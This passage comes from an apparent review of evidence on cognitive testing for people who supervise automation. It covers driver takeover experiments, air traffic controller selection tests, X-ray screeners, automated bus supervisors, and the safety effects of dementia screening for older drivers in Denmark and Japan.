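The result for inhibitory control is stranger, because people who were better at ignoring distractions crashed more. *Highly automated driving* suggests that these drivers ignored the road while they were reading and found it harder to turn their attention away from the text. Marti and colleagues, who devised the scenario, had seen some drivers keep looking at the side screen after the text had gone. The explanation is reasonable, but testing it would take eye-tracking data, which *Highly automated driving* doesn't report. The result could also be due to chance.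 One standard deviation on the arrow test was about two answers out of 80, a very small difference to judge anyone's driving by.

If the finding is real, an employer who assumed that more of every mental ability is better would have chosen some of the wrong people.

### Older drivers in Guangzhou

Age-related decline is the usual reason for giving drivers a cognitive test. For *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, a 2025 manuscript for the 2026 meeting of the US Transportation Research Board, Yan, Wang and He tested 12 drivers aged 21 to 28 and 12 aged 56 to 67 at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's campus in Guangzhou. They conclude that driving automation does not remove the need to test older drivers' mental abilities when licensing them.

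The drivers used a simulated Level 2 car travelling at 90 km/h while listening to a series of numbers and repeating each one only after hearing the next. Four times, they met a situation that called for a takeover. The car gave no takeover request, so they had to decide for themselves when to step in.

Before the drive, everyone took a working memory test that mixes simple sums with a list to remember. The researchers then used k-means clustering, which groups similar people together, to sort the drivers by age and by their accuracy and speed on the test. Since nobody was between 28 and 56, including age almost guaranteed that the younger drivers would end up together, and all 12 did. The older drivers were split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The reported average ages imply that the high-scoring group had eight people and the low-scoring group had four.

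The study had no group of younger drivers with low working memory, so any difference between the younger drivers and the four low-scoring older ones could come from age, working memory or both. Only the comparison between the two older groups gives much evidence about working memory, and it depends on four people, who may also have differed from the other eight in eyesight, driving experience or familiarity with computers. The statistics make this evidence look stronger than it is, because for many results they imply more than 1,100 independent observations, although the study had only 24 drivers with four takeovers each.

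Yan and colleagues also report that the high-scoring older drivers did about as well as the younger ones. But the two groups had only eight and 12 people, so a statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

The low-scoring group's results don't clearly show dangerous driving either. These drivers took over after 80 seconds on average, compared with 143 seconds for the other older drivers and 158 for the younger ones. They drove more slowly during the takeover, and at their closest to the vehicle or obstacle ahead they were 38 seconds from hitting it, compared with 17 and 8 seconds for the other groups. The researchers call this a conservative strategy, and it is close to what was needed in the San Antonio crash.

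The low-scoring drivers were less steady during the number task. Their position in the lane varied by about 10 centimetres, compared with 5 and 4 in the other groups, and their speed varied more. But the younger drivers' speed varied by only 0.04 metres per second, which is steadier than anyone can hold an accelerator pedal, so their cars were probably still driving themselves. The low-scoring drivers had taken over earlier and were probably driving by hand for more of that time, which may explain some of their unsteadiness. None of the 20 measures recorded whether a driver hit anything.

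Even a much larger version of this experiment would provide little evidence about licensing. The researchers used a dementia questionnaire to exclude people with signs of cognitive impairment, the people a licensing test would be meant to identify. To support their conclusion, they would need to include such drivers, measure ability and age separately, and show that a particular score predicts crashes better than age and driving record do.

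Nobody appears to have repeated either the French or the Guangzhou experiment in 2026. The closest later test, by Hajian, Ye and colleagues (2025), did include people with impairments. *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups* compared 10 older adults with normal cognition, 10 who felt that their thinking had declined, and seven with mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. Each responded to four takeover requests in a realistic simulator in Toronto. The groups didn't differ significantly in reaction time, steering or lane position. However, comparing 10 people with seven would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations. Hajian and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to give much confidence.

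### The ability that matters may depend on the situation

*Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 drivers averaging 28 years old with 35 averaging 73, in Tsukuba, Japan. In a simulated Level 3 car, drivers followed another vehicle until it changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck. They then had four seconds to take over and move into a lane with other cars in it. Each driver did this with and without a secondary task, listening to letters and pressing a button when they heard a particular one.

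When drivers had no secondary task, those who updated their working memory more accurately steered more steadily (a correlation of 0.26). When drivers had a secondary task, those who switched more easily between mental tasks steered more steadily (0.29). The researchers suggest that a busy driver has to switch tasks, while a driver who is already watching the road mainly has to keep track of the traffic.

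That makes sense, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Task switching also had a correlation of 0.22 with steady steering when there was no secondary task, just short of statistical significance, and the difference between 0.22 and 0.29 could easily be chance. The study tested 20 correlations, covering five ability scores, two driving measures and two conditions. Two were significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

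Age could also explain part of these correlations, because Peng and colleagues calculated them across both age groups together. Older drivers had lower test scores and steered less steadily, so scores and steadiness would be correlated even if ability had no effect within either group. Given the reported group differences, age alone could produce a correlation of about 0.2 between accuracy on the harder memory test and steady steering. Much of the 0.26 correlation for updating may therefore come from the 45-year age gap between the two halves of the sample.

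None of the abilities tested predicted how close drivers came to a collision when they changed lanes. Steady steering is desirable, but it does not ensure that a driver avoids other cars.

The French researchers say that working memory was key in both studies, though the test results were less consistent. Peng and colleagues measured updating with an n-back task, in which people compare each item with one shown earlier. The French team also used an n-back task, but neither of its two scores made it into their best model; only the Corsi test did. Their test of task switching was also left out, perhaps because the text stopped before the takeover request and drivers had less switching to do. An authority choosing a test would have to know which ability matters, which test of it to use, and what drivers will be doing when the alarm sounds.

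### Age and experience

A driver's age is a poor substitute for a test of ability. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found no consistent effect of age on how quickly drivers take over. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when their hands were free, when their task left their eyes free, when they could hear or feel the alarm, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

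Studies disagree about whether older drivers take over more slowly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, compares two of them. In one, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds to take over, compared with 3.6 seconds for younger drivers. The other found no significant difference, and in some conditions the older drivers were slightly faster. The relationship between age and takeover time may not be linear. In a 2026 eye-tracking experiment, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, middle-aged drivers were slower.

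These results don't show that older drivers are equally safe, since speed is only part of a good takeover. The meta-analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality, as L3Pilot, a European project on automated driving, noted in a presentation (2020). It also used averages, which can hide the few very slow drivers who crash. In an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, cited in the French paper, distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as undistracted ones but then drove worse. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, older drivers steered less steadily but came no closer to a collision.

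Driving experience is a better predictor. According to the French researchers' review of earlier work, experienced drivers consistently take over more skilfully than novices, though not more quickly. In their own data, annual mileage helped predict success, but years since getting a licence did not. Recent practice may therefore matter more than having held a licence for a long time. But people who drive a lot may differ in other ways, such as confidence or health, so the result doesn't show that extra driving would make anyone safer.

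Fixed characteristics also leave out the driver's state at the time, which a test taken months earlier can't measure. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each. Their models first used only characteristics such as age, experience and driving style, then added measures of drivers' awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity. Greater awareness went with faster responses, and more spare capacity went with better takeovers. Some of these measures came from questionnaires filled in after each takeover, so drivers may have given higher ratings because they had just done well.

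### Answering an alarm and noticing a silent failure

In the French experiment, the text stopped, an alert appeared on the side screen and the car gave an audio prompt. Peng and colleagues' drivers heard a spoken message. Drivers in both experiments still had to understand the traffic, choose what to do and do it, but they didn't have to notice that the automation had reached its limit. So these experiments test the later steps of supervision and skip most of the earlier ones, where the San Antonio driver failed.

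Takeover alerts were associated with a 64.7% shorter takeover time in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving. Without an alert, much of the delay is presumably the time people take to notice that something is wrong. If people differ mainly in how quickly they notice, an experiment with an alarm will miss most of what separates good supervisors from bad ones.

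The Guangzhou experiment left out the alarm, but its drivers, like Leidheiser's participants, had good reason to expect failures. The researchers told them that the car couldn't detect stationary objects, had them repeat its limitations aloud, and then gave them four situations to deal with in one session.

Silent failures also need to be scored differently. An alarm marks when the takeover should begin, and a faster response is usually better. Without an alarm, a driver who takes over early may have spotted the problem or may just distrust the car. The low-scoring older drivers in Guangzhou could have been doing either. To find out, researchers would have to count how often drivers took over when nothing was wrong, as well as how often they took over when the system failed.

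A test that picks out good Level 3 drivers might even pick the wrong people for Level 2. The French drivers were supposed to be reading, and those who were good at ignoring distractions may have ignored the road. In a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to watch the road, so the same ability could help them ignore a phone or a navigation screen.

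## Records from jobs that already select operators by test

Some employers have tested applicants for years and kept records of how well the people they hired did. These records can show whether test scores still predict performance after months of training and real work, which an afternoon's experiment can't. In air traffic control, which has some of the fullest records, scores still predict performance, but far less well than the studies used to justify the tests suggested.

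### How the US tests air traffic controllers

In 2002 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a computerised test battery called AT-SAT to screen applicants who had no experience as air traffic controllers. It had eight parts. Applicants read clusters of dials, solved problems about speed and distance, scanned a moving display for targets, worked out angles, completed analogies and ran a virtual production line. They also directed aircraft in a simple radar simulation and answered questions about their experiences and habits.

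*The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery* (Broach, Byrne and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies that supported the battery. In one, about 1,000 working controllers who handled traffic between airports took the test. Their scores correlated at 0.52 with a measure of job performance that combined peer and supervisor ratings with a computer-based exercise. In the other, the correlation was 0.42 among 302 tower controllers. The 0.42 is probably a little too high, because it uses the weighting of the battery's eight parts that best fitted those same 302 controllers.

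These were concurrent studies, in which people already in the job took the test. Broach and colleagues instead followed 1,950 controllers whom the FAA had hired using the test and who joined between 2007 and 2009. They counted controllers as successful if they became fully certified at the first facility they were sent to. On average, 34 months passed between the test and the outcome. The correlation between test scores and success was 0.127, so scores explained 1.6% of the variance.

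Even a correlation that small can save an employer money. Among recruits who scored 85 or more, 82% became certified, compared with 71% of those who scored between 70 and 85. Broach and colleagues estimate that hiring only from the higher band would have avoided 77 failures and saved about $7 million. But the FAA would have had to replace the 261 lower scorers, and at the higher band's failure rate, about 48 of the replacements would have failed. That leaves a net reduction of 29 failures, worth about $2.7 million. The FAA would also have rejected 184 people who became certified.

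These studies examined how well the test predicted ratings, performance on a computer exercise and completion of training. None used accidents or near misses as an outcome.

### Why records of hired people understate a test

Part of the drop from 0.52 to 0.127 comes from range restriction. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, and if it hires high scorers, their scores are similar. Suppose we rank ten job applicants from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), once by test score and once by how well they would perform if hired.

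| Rank on the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on performance | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

Across all ten applicants, the correlation between test scores and performance is 0.71. If the employer hires the top four scorers, the correlation among them is only 0.29. The employer might decide that the test is poor, even though it kept out the four worst performers.

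Researchers can estimate the correlation among all applicants if they know how widely the applicants' scores varied:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. For AT-SAT these were 9.39 and 6.27, so u is about 1.5 and the correlation rises from 0.127 to 0.188.

The pass-or-fail outcome also lowers the correlation, because a recruit who barely certified counts the same as an outstanding one. When 80% of recruits pass, the correlation is about 30% lower than a finer measure would show. Correcting for both problems gives a correlation of about 0.27, which is still about half of 0.52.

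The rest of the gap may exist partly because recruits who failed at the FAA's training academy never entered the data, so the 1,950 had passed another round of selection. Some people probably left for reasons that no aptitude test could predict, such as housing costs or childcare. The 0.52 figure may also be too high, because part of the performance measure was a computer exercise, and people who do well on one computer test tend to do well on another.

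### The argument over cognitive tests in general

Corrections for range restriction also affect estimates of how well ability tests predict performance in every occupation. For two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed the evidence and put the correlation at 0.31, which lowers the share of variance explained from 26% to about 10%.

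Sackett and colleagues objected to the corrections, not to the original data. Earlier reviewers often didn't know how restricted a study's scores were, so they borrowed a typical value from studies that reported it. Those were mostly studies of applicants whom an employer had hired partly on the test. The reviewers then applied the same correction to concurrent studies, where the workers had usually got their jobs in some other way and their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. If the standard deviation of applicants' scores is 1.5 times that of workers' scores (u = 1.5), the correction raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues recommended making no correction in a concurrent study without good evidence about the applicants.

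Defenders of the older figure, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, reply that current workers are a selected group too. Employers choose people by education and interviews, which are related to ability, and weak performers tend to leave or lose their jobs. They argue that leaving the figure uncorrected would therefore underestimate the test. Both sides have a point, and the right correction depends on how the employer hired, which old studies often don't record.

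Correcting for range restriction raised the concurrent figure for AT-SAT from 0.52 to 0.68, so interpreting the higher figure requires knowing how the FAA had chosen those 1,000 controllers. The general figures of 0.40 or more that Brady and colleagues cite for mental ability depend on similar corrections.

Sackett and colleagues also changed the ranking of selection methods, placing structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40) above cognitive ability tests. That favours testing people on something close to the job, although employers can't test job knowledge in applicants who have never done the work.

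### The newer US test, and the value of a college course

In November 2016, the FAA introduced a new test for air traffic controller applicants, the AT-SA. It covers skills including mathematical ability, decision-making, spatial comprehension, memory and planning. The FAA chose the test's content carefully, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no plan to check whether the test identified successful controllers. FAA officials later said they had considered comparing scores with certification but couldn't because their three databases had no common identifier for each person.

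The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, matched the records itself. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) covers people who applied between 2017 and 2022. Among those who started at the academy, 58% of people who scored above 85 were certified or still in training, compared with 45% of those who scored between 80 and 84.9. Among everyone who received a provisional job offer, the figures were 29% and 9%, but many of the lower scorers in this larger group dropped out during medical and security checks, before they were taught to control aircraft.

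The table shows who completed the academy, calculated from GAO's counts.

| Group | Started at the academy | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 70 to 84.9 | 353 | 57% |
| Scored 85 to 94.9 | 2,464 | 65% |
| Scored 95 to 100 | 1,143 | 71% |
| Had attended a college controller programme | 914 | 76% |
| Had not attended one | 3,050 | 63% |

Assigning everyone in a score band the band's middle score gives a correlation of about 0.08 between score and completing the academy. Range restriction lowers this figure, as it did for AT-SAT, and so does recording the outcome only as pass or fail. Even so, AT-SA does not seem to predict training success much better than the test it replaced.

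Attending a college controller programme made about as much difference as moving from the lowest score group to the highest. This is weak evidence for training over selection, because the college students had chosen to spend years preparing for this career and were probably more committed and better informed about the work. GAO did not adjust for such differences, and calls its data illustrative because some records were missing or didn't match. The FAA now lets graduates of approved college programmes skip the academy and go straight to on-the-job training, and their results should give a better idea of how much the teaching itself helps.

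FAA officials told GAO that they planned to have a refreshed test ready in 2026. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that the Inspector General has begun an audit of controller hiring and training because of concern about how many trainees fail to finish.

### Europe's test, and a changing job

Many European employers select air traffic controllers with FEAST, a test system run by the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL. EUROCONTROL's Marc Damitz describes it in *Follow up questions Training Panel* (2026), a set of written answers published by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. Applicants take tests of attention, processing speed, multitasking and spatial ability, then work-sample tests that imitate the demands of controlling aircraft. Many employers add a personality questionnaire, and Damitz recommends ending with a structured interview.

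EUROCONTROL first checked FEAST by comparing qualified controllers with inexperienced applicants. The controllers scored higher on average, but this is weak evidence that the test predicts anything, because years of controlling traffic might raise a person's score. Damitz points out that working controllers with nothing at stake may not try very hard, which would lower their scores. EUROCONTROL now relies mainly on comparing applicants' scores with their later training results. Damitz gives no correlations, so his answers don't show whether FEAST does better than the American tests.

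Companies sell exercises that resemble the FEAST selection test, and EUROCONTROL now offers free practice so that applicants who can't pay aren't at a disadvantage. Adrian Flora of ROMATSA, the Romanian air traffic service, warns that the test will predict performance less well over time if candidates train for it. He recommends regularly comparing test scores with how people do in on-the-job training.

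FEAST is especially relevant to supervision because its developers are already adapting it to a more automated job. Damitz expects controllers to spend more time monitoring information from automated sources without acting on it, while staying ready to take over completely. He thinks they will need much the same abilities as today, but that visual scanning, sustained attention and mental flexibility will matter more. EUROCONTROL has added tests aimed at this kind of monitoring. To learn whether the tests work, it would have to compare scores with how well controllers handle automation failures. Success in today's training isn't a good substitute, since several panel members complain that the training still concentrates on controlling traffic by hand.

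An employer may learn more from how a person responds to training than from any test taken beforehand. Dirch Jans of GATE, a training company, says that no single test separates a slow learner from someone who will never reach the standard. Instructors look at whether a trainee makes fewer errors over time and acts differently after feedback. Selecting people this way is expensive. Broach and colleagues put the cost of a trainee at $93,000 a year.

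### Remote pilots and video gamers

The US Air Force has selected pilots for its remotely piloted aircraft using much the same score as for pilots who fly on board. The score combines a written aptitude test, a computer-based test of coordination and multitasking, and hours of flying experience. Thomas Carretta, an Air Force psychologist, reported in 2013 that it predicted who would complete remote-pilot training about as well as it predicted who would complete ordinary pilot training. The outcome was again completion of training, which doesn't show who would notice a fault several hours into a quiet mission.

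Video gamers seem like obvious candidates for this work because they are used to controlling things on a screen. In 2017, Jacqueline Wheatcroft and colleagues at the University of Liverpool compared gamers with private and professional pilots. The 60 participants made decisions during a simulated flight of an uncrewed cargo aircraft and rated their confidence in each one. Gamers and professional pilots were the most confident. The gamers' confidence also matched their accuracy fairly consistently, even as the decisions became more dangerous. This is useful for someone who must decide whether to overrule a machine, but the study was a small simulation and did not track how people hired for the job performed.

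People who train controllers are more doubtful, though the three quoted here give no data. In IFATCA's panel, Anne Kathrine Jensen of the training academy Entry Point North says the abilities associated with gaming are not strong predictors of success in controller training. Jans says targeting gamers has had little effect on training success in Europe. Flora thinks gamers have some relevant skills, such as spatial awareness, but that games reward risk-taking and make failure part of play.

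Even if gamers clearly did better, that wouldn't show that gaming was the cause, because people with quick reactions and good spatial ability may enjoy games more. The cause matters much more to an employer who plans to train weak recruits by having them play games than to one who only wants to identify good recruits.

### Airport X-ray screeners

Screening bags resembles supervising an automated system more closely than flying or directing aircraft does. A screener looks at images produced by a machine, nearly all of which show harmless bags, and a miss could be disastrous. Because real weapons are rare, airports use software that inserts fictional threats into images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them. Each screener therefore builds up a detection score during ordinary work.

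Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues in Zurich developed a selection test for this job, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test. People taking it look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. The researchers chose these weapons because even beginners know their shapes, so scores depend less on experience. A weapon is harder to find when it lies at an unusual angle, overlaps with other objects or sits in a crowded bag. Diana Hardmeier, Franziska Hofer and Schwaninger reported in 2006 that screeners hired with the help of the test detected threats better than colleagues hired without it. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the test may not account for all of the advantage.

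Saskia Koller and colleagues, from the same group, published a study of computer-based training in 2008. Some screeners practised regularly with a program that adapted to what each person found difficult, and others used a different program. After six months, the screeners with the adaptive program had improved much more. Some of the improvement carried over to similar-looking threats that hadn't appeared in their training.

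None of these studies tested selection and training on the same people, so they can't show which helps more, but they suggest that the two help with different things. Someone with excellent spatial ability will still miss the parts of a bomb if they don't know what a detonator looks like on an X-ray. Training can teach that fairly quickly, and an airport can keep adding new threats to it. The selection test identifies people who can recognise a familiar object when it is rotated or half hidden, which may be harder to teach. If an airport could use only one, training would probably be the better choice, since almost no applicant arrives knowing what the prohibited items look like on the screen. But the same group developed both the selection test and the adaptive training program, so independent studies of both would be valuable.

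For supervisors of automation, knowing how a particular system fails is the equivalent of knowing what a detonator looks like. The San Antonio driver would not have learned about his car's 65 mph limit from a test of spatial ability.

### Choosing people to supervise automated buses

Most of these records describe people who do the task themselves, such as controllers directing aircraft and screeners searching bags, whereas the supervisor of an automated system may do nothing for hours. Some of the evidence should still apply to supervisors, since Griffiths and colleagues found that skill at the manual task predicts how well people intervene. But an employer could be wrong to assume that its best operators will also make its best supervisors.

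In *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019) at the University of the West of England review how bus companies might recruit, test and train staff who ride on automated buses and take over when necessary. This job barely exists. They conclude that it is "very questionable" whether the best drivers of ordinary buses would also be the best at it.

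Their main reason is fatigue. They describe a simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues in which some people drove through gusts of wind that kept pushing the car off course, while others only monitored a fully automated car. The first group became tired from working hard. The second group lost interest in the task, and it was this passive fatigue that made people worse at braking and steering in an emergency. Thirty minutes was enough to produce a change. A company that picks drivers for their ability to cope with heavy traffic and difficult passengers may therefore choose people who do badly when nothing happens.

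Calvert and colleagues list tests that a bus company could use, many of them taken from the selection of train drivers in Britain.

| What the supervisor needs | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Staying alert when little happens | A vigilance test with rare signals over a long period |
| Dividing attention between the road and the controls | Tests of selective and divided attention |
| Anticipating what traffic will do | A test of decisions about traffic scenes |
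| Taking over by hand | Reaction-time and two-hand coordination tests |
| Appropriate trust in automation | Questionnaires about trust |
| Avoiding needless risks | Questionnaires about risk-taking and sensation-seeking |

The vigilance test looks the most promising, because it resembles the part of the job that ordinary driving tests leave out. The trust questionnaires make less sense at hiring, because an applicant who has never ridden in the bus can't know how reliable it is. The review also lists questionnaires that rate how demanding a task is or how usable a system is, which could help a company improve the bus but don't measure the applicant.

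In a study of Indian bus drivers cited by Calvert and colleagues, drivers who scored either very high or very low on susceptibility to boredom, a personality trait, were more likely to have crashed. Calvert and colleagues suggest that people at one extreme take risks for excitement, while those at the other may lose attention or fall asleep, so the calmest applicant is not necessarily the safest. Because a correlation measures only linear relationships, it could be close to zero for a test like this even if the scores were useful. A company would do better to compare crash rates across low, middle and high scorers.

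The review recommends simulator training followed by a period in a real bus alongside a "buddy". Time in a real bus matters because a short simulator session can't reproduce the boredom of a full shift. British bus companies already do something similar. At Stagecoach, for example, new drivers work shifts with a mentor for about two weeks after their main training. Calvert and colleagues also suggest frequent refresher training, because people who rarely drive by hand may lose the skill.

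Trials of automated vehicles may mislead companies about who is good at this job. Test drivers expect failures, as do the participants in many laboratory studies. Once a bus is reliable enough to carry passengers every day, its supervisor will work longer shifts with fewer interruptions, so an excellent test driver could be a poor supervisor in regular service.

Calvert and colleagues found little research on people who supervise automated buses, so their list of tests is a set of reasonable guesses. A company could check them by testing all its first recruits, ignoring the scores when hiring, and then seeing whether the scores predict who stays alert and takes over well. Ignoring the scores would avoid range restriction, where hiring only high scorers can hide a link between scores and performance. Many bus companies already have equipment that records harsh braking and films the cab, which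 would provide some of the data. The FAA's experience suggests that the company should also decide before it starts how to match each person's test score to their later record.

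## What a cognitive pass mark in driver licensing would do

A state could require all drivers to take the kind of cognitive test that employers give job applicants. It could refuse a licence to anyone who scored below a set mark, or it could let them drive by hand but not use automation that needs supervising. The nearest real examples are the dementia tests that Denmark and Japan added to licence renewal for older drivers. The effects of those policies give little reason to expect a large gain in safety, and some reason to expect harm to people who stop driving.

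### How many unsafe drivers would fail

Suppose a licensing authority fails the 10% of drivers who score lowest on a cognitive test, and that the worst 10% at supervising automation are unsafe. Suppose also that test scores and supervising skill both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.43, the average that Brady and colleagues found for working memory and performance with automation in the laboratory. Of 1,000 drivers, 100 would be unsafe and 100 would fail the test. Only 28 of the unsafe drivers would fail, so the authority would license the other 72 and bar 72 safe drivers.

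The table shows the same calculation for other correlations. The share of unsafe drivers who fail is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation r both fall in their lowest tenth, divided by 0.10.

| Correlation r | Unsafe drivers who fail (of 100) | Safe drivers who fail (of 900) | Share of those failed who are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a lottery) | 10 | 90 | 90% |
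| 0.21 | 18 | 82 | 82% |
| 0.30 | 22 | 78 | 78% |
| 0.43 | 28 | 72 | 72% |
| 0.70 | 47 | 53 | 53% |

The row for 0.21 roughly matches the Corsi test in the French simulator experiment. Even at 0.70, more than half of the unsafe drivers would pass.

At 0.43, the test helps identify unsafe drivers, but a driver who fails is still probably safe. The chance of being unsafe is 28% for a driver who fails and 8% for one who passes.

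Moving the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. To fail half of the unsafe drivers at r = 0.43, the authority would have to fail about 23% of all drivers, and 78% of those who failed would be safe. The results are worse if "unsafe" means only the worst 1% of drivers and the authority fails only the lowest-scoring 1%. In that case, about 10% of the unsafe drivers would fail, and nine in ten of the people who failed would be safe.

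These figures probably overstate how well the test would work, because 0.43 is the correlation with overall performance in experiments, not with catching failures, let alone with crashes. But they may understate it if a difference of ten points matters more at the bottom of the range than in the middle, since the calculation assumes it matters equally. If nearly everyone above some minimum copes well and people below it cope very badly, a pass mark set at that minimum would work much better than the correlation suggests. Dementia is the most plausible example of this pattern.

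An employer can tolerate these errors more easily than a state can. With 1,000 applicants for 100 places, it has to reject 900 people whatever selection method it uses, and the good applicants it rejects can look for work elsewhere. It also gains from each rejection, because somebody with a higher score takes the job. A licensing authority has no fixed number of licences to issue and would turn nobody away without the test. All 72 safe drivers therefore lose their licences because of the test, nobody better takes their place, and they still need to get around.

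Even a perfect test of impairment would bar many people who were never going to crash. Siren and Meng (2010) give an example in their evaluation of Denmark's screening, *Helbredsmæssig kontrol ved ældre bilisters kørekortsfornyelse*. About 1 in 1,500 Danish adults is killed or seriously injured in traffic, and some studies put the risk for people with dementia at up to three times the normal level, or 1 in 500. If Denmark had about 8,000 drivers with severe dementia, identifying them all and stopping them from driving would prevent about 15 crashes. For each crash prevented, 499 people who would not have crashed would lose their licences. The example appears to cover a single year, so it overstates the number of licences lost per crash prevented. If those people would otherwise have driven for five more years, the number would be nearer 100.

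### Denmark's dementia test

Danish drivers already had to see a doctor to renew their licences at 70, 74, 76, 78 and 80, and every year after that. From 1 May 2006, the doctor also had to give them a short cognitive test, which consisted of a clock-drawing task and part of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common dementia screen. If a driver did poorly, the police could send them for a road test or ask for specialist evidence before deciding whether to renew the licence.

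One county tried the cognitive test before the national launch. In the six months before the trial, 15 of 2,631 applicants didn't get their licences renewed, compared with 50 of 3,460 in the ten months after it began. People lost their licences because they failed a road test or didn't turn up for it. The researchers concluded that the cognitive test could improve road safety, but they hadn't looked at crashes.

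Siren and Meng counted fatal crashes among older and younger people in the 32 months before the national launch and the 32 months after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers aged 70 or over in crashes that killed someone | 72 | 82 |
| Drivers aged 18 to 69 in crashes that killed someone | 702 | 753 |
| Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders aged 70 or over | 81 | 112 |
| Deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and moped riders aged 18 to 69 | 195 | 213 |

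The researchers found no sign that the cognitive test had made older drivers safer. They suspect it led some older people to walk or cycle instead of driving, which is more dangerous for a frail person.

The evidence on both points is weaker than this suggests. Adjusted for population growth, the counts of 72 and 82 crashes are consistent with anything from an 18% fall to a 54% rise in older drivers' risk. Many drivers also hadn't taken the test by the end of the study, because someone who renewed at 70 in early 2006 wouldn't take it until 74.

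Siren and Meng calculate that chance would produce such a large rise in deaths outside cars less than one time in a thousand. But their calculation treats the 81 earlier deaths as an exact baseline, when that number also varies by chance. Allowing for chance in both periods raises the probability to about 4%. Deaths among younger pedestrians and cyclists rose too, and the difference between the two age groups' increases could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.2). The Danish result is a reasonable warning, but not strong evidence.

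Most comparisons between places have found no safety benefit from screening older drivers. Siren and Meng describe a comparison of Finland, which required a medical certificate at 70, with Sweden, which had no age-based screening. Finland's older drivers were no safer, and more of its older pedestrians and cyclists were hurt. Another study compared Sydney, which required medical examinations and road tests, with Melbourne, which required neither. It found no benefit from Sydney's rules, even after allowing for how much people drove. Mitchell (2008), in *The licensing of older drivers in Europe*, compared seven countries and found no evidence that any renewal rule affected the overall safety of drivers over 65. Siren and Haustein (2015), in *Driving licences and medical screening in old age*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that the benefits of age-based screening outweigh the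 disadvantages. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own, because countries differ in many ways besides their licensing rules.

The one partial exception is an American study by Grabowski and colleagues, also cited by Siren and Meng, which linked in-person renewal to fewer deaths, but only among people aged 85 and over. Requiring eye tests or road tests as well was not linked to any further reduction. Perhaps the trip to the licensing office was enough to deter the frailest drivers from renewing.

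In 2017 the Danish government decided to drop the compulsory doctor's visit for older drivers. The transport minister, Ole Birk Olesen, argued that research had not shown them to be more dangerous than other drivers, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danish government removing mandatory doctor visits for elderly drivers* (2017).

### Japan's test, before and after 2017

Japan has much more data. Since June 2009, drivers aged 75 and over have had to take a cognitive test when they renew their licence, normally every three years. *Validation of a Cognitive Self-Assessment Tool Simulating Japan's Official Digital Test* explains that the tasks cover awareness of the date and time, and recall with the help of cues. At first, people whose scores suggested dementia could still renew, and had to see a doctor only if they later committed a traffic violation. From March 2017, they had to see a doctor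 before renewing, and could lose their licence if diagnosed with dementia.

The 2009 version of the test did not measurably reduce older drivers' crash rate. Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara (2019), in *Effect of a cognitive test at license renewal for older drivers*, divided the crash rate of drivers aged 75 and over by the rate for those aged 70 to 74, who didn't take the test. Safer cars or better roads should help both groups about equally, so a fall in this ratio would suggest that the test worked. In monthly police data from 2005 to 2016, the ratio didn't fall significantly after the test began.

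In *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*, the same researchers applied the method to people hurt while walking or cycling. Among women aged 75 to 84, the ratio began to rise when the test was introduced. It had started at 0.86 for women aged 75 to 79 and 0.71 for those aged 80 to 84, and by May 2012 it was about 0.08 to 0.09 higher than if the earlier trend had continued. Among men over 80 and women over 85, it began to rise only after June 2012. Ichikawa and colleagues think people who gave up driving were walking and cycling more.

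They may be right, but they had no data on how far anyone walked or cycled. Injury rates were also falling over the whole period, and they seem to have fallen fastest among women aged 70 to 74, the comparison group, which could have raised the ratio. The timing for men also fits their explanation poorly, because every driver had taken the test at least once by June 2012, and those it scared into giving up driving should mostly have stopped by then.

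The stricter rule of 2017 looks more effective. *Association between mandatory cognitive testing for license renewal and motor vehicle collisions* (Inada, Tomio and colleagues, 2023) again used people aged 70 to 74 for comparison. It estimates that drivers aged 75 and over had 3,670 fewer collisions up to December 2019 than the earlier trend implied (95% confidence interval 2,104 to 5,125). Collisions fell only among men. The paper also estimates 959 extra injuries among older pedestrians and cyclists (24 to 1,834).

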